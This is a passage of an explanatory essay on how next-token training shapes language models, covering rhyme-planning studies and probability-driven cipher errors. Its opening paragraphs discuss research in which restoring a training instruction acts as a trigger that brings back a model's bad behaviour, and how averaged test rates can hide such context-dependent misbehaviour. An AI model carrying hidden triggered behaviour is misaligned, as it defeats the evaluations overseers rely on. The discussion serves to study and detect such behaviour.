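*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training instruction as a possible trigger, since restoring it or a close paraphrase can bring back the bad behaviour. In its test, three open models from the Llama and Qwen families answer the same questions with and without that instruction. One proposed remedy is to train the inoculated model again, with the instruction restored, on the good answers it gives without the instruction.

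An average over prompts could easily hide such a trigger. If a model misbehaves 40 per cent of the time after 5 per cent of prompts and never after the rest, its overall rate is 2 per cent, the same as for a model that misbehaves 2 per cent of the time after every prompt. Testers would need to sort the cases by context to tell the two models apart, as with marginal fitness.

These experiments kept the text that models were trained to reproduce the same but changed the request, and the models behaved differently afterwards. Knowing which answers a model learned to give is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour. The objective strengthens those answers but doesn't constrain how the model responds to requests that never appeared in training, as with multiplications larger than any in the training texts.

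### Looking for a rhyme before the line is written

A model that writes one token at a time could still choose the last word of a line before writing the first word. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported evidence that their model Claude Haiku does this when it writes rhyming couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes the two possibilities the researchers distinguished. An improvising model picks a rhyme only at the end of the line, while a planning model picks a candidate word in advance and writes the line to lead up to it.

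*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, information about the coming rhyme appears inside the model at the end of the first line. In backward planning, the model uses that information to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and similarities to Anthropic's findings.

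Evidence for the forward stage alone is weaker than it may look. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the final word of a couplet from a model's activations at different points. The classifiers did much better at the end of the first line and at the line break than at points within the second line. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, this information became noticeable at the line break only in larger models. But the last word of the first line determines which words will rhyme, so a model that merely stored the sound of that word could give the classifier much of the information it needs without planning anything.

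An experimenter can test for backward planning by changing the supposed plan at the line break without changing the text. If the model has planned, it should write a different line that leads naturally to the new rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* tests this in open models by strengthening the internal features associated with a chosen word. The word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The change affected the next token but never redirected the rhyme, by any of six ways of counting.

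That is strong evidence against one kind of plan in those models, but not against planning in general. The researchers searched for features that make a model write a particular word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form. They also studied different models than Anthropic did, and used different tools.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a mechanism closer to improvisation. It traces how features inside the models affect one another as the models complete couplets. The larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct the model's attention back to the first line, from which it retrieves the rhyming sound. Experiments on those features confirmed this effect. A larger model can therefore have a clear mechanism for rhyming without choosing the rhyme before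 it starts the line.

Next-token training is compatible with both mechanisms. The loss on the final word depends on earlier computations whose results the model can pass forward, so training can strengthen a computation at the line break that only helps eight words later. But a model could achieve the same loss on that word by looking back for the sound at the last moment. None of these experiments changed the objective, so they cannot show whether it produced or prevented planning. If Anthropic's result holds, they do show that a model trained on next tokens can prepare for later ones. Models trained in broadly the same way differ with size, so the objective alone does not determine which mechanism a model will have.

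### Errors predicted from next-word training

The objective is a better explanation when it predicts a mistake that nobody would otherwise expect. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reasoned about language models much as biologists reason about human back pain, which may come from a mismatch between what shaped the body and how people now use it. Training a model to predict the next word makes it sensitive to how probable text is. The paper therefore predicted that models would do worse on tasks with a single right answer when that answer was an improbable string of words. It also predicted that the probability of the question would have a smaller effect.

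A shift cipher shows why this is surprising. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". Decoding an unlikely sentence takes the same steps as decoding a likely one, so a program that followed the rule would do both equally well.

The effect persisted in at least one model trained to reason at length. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping words and reversing lists. On shift ciphers, o1 got 92 per cent right when the answers were most probable and 47 per cent when they were least probable. In all four tasks, it also tended to write more tokens before answering when the answer was improbable. It often did better than earlier models, especially at swapping words, so its later training had helped but had not removed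 the pattern. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, and these results don't show whether current models still make the same errors.

The researchers did not vary the training objective either. They varied the answers, so the results directly show an effect of probability but support the claim about training only indirectly. A learner with a different objective might make the same errors if it learned from the same texts. Suppose a decoder's reading of the letters favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 60 to 40, but the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary writing. Combining the two gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 10), or 13 per cent. Any system that is uncertain about the letters and has information about which sentences are common would tend towards the wrong answer, however it got that information.

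There is also a theoretical argument that next-token training shapes a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. They prove that if a model predicts the next token accurately enough, and several further conditions hold, its internal representation of a text is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts. Their results from simulations and three families of language models were consistent with this. But the theorem applies only to the representation from which the model directly calculates its next-token probabilities. It doesn't show how the earlier layers compute that representation, including whether they decode a cipher by applying the rule or by guessing a likely sentence.

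The errors are still better evidence that next-token training has an effect than the ability to multiply was, because someone who knew only that o1 could follow the cipher's rule would not have predicted them. To separate the objective from the texts, experimenters would have to train models of one design on the same texts with different objectives, then compare the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers. If the gap shrank when they replaced next-token prediction, they could attribute that part of the error to the objective. If it did not, the distribution of the training texts would be the more likely cause.
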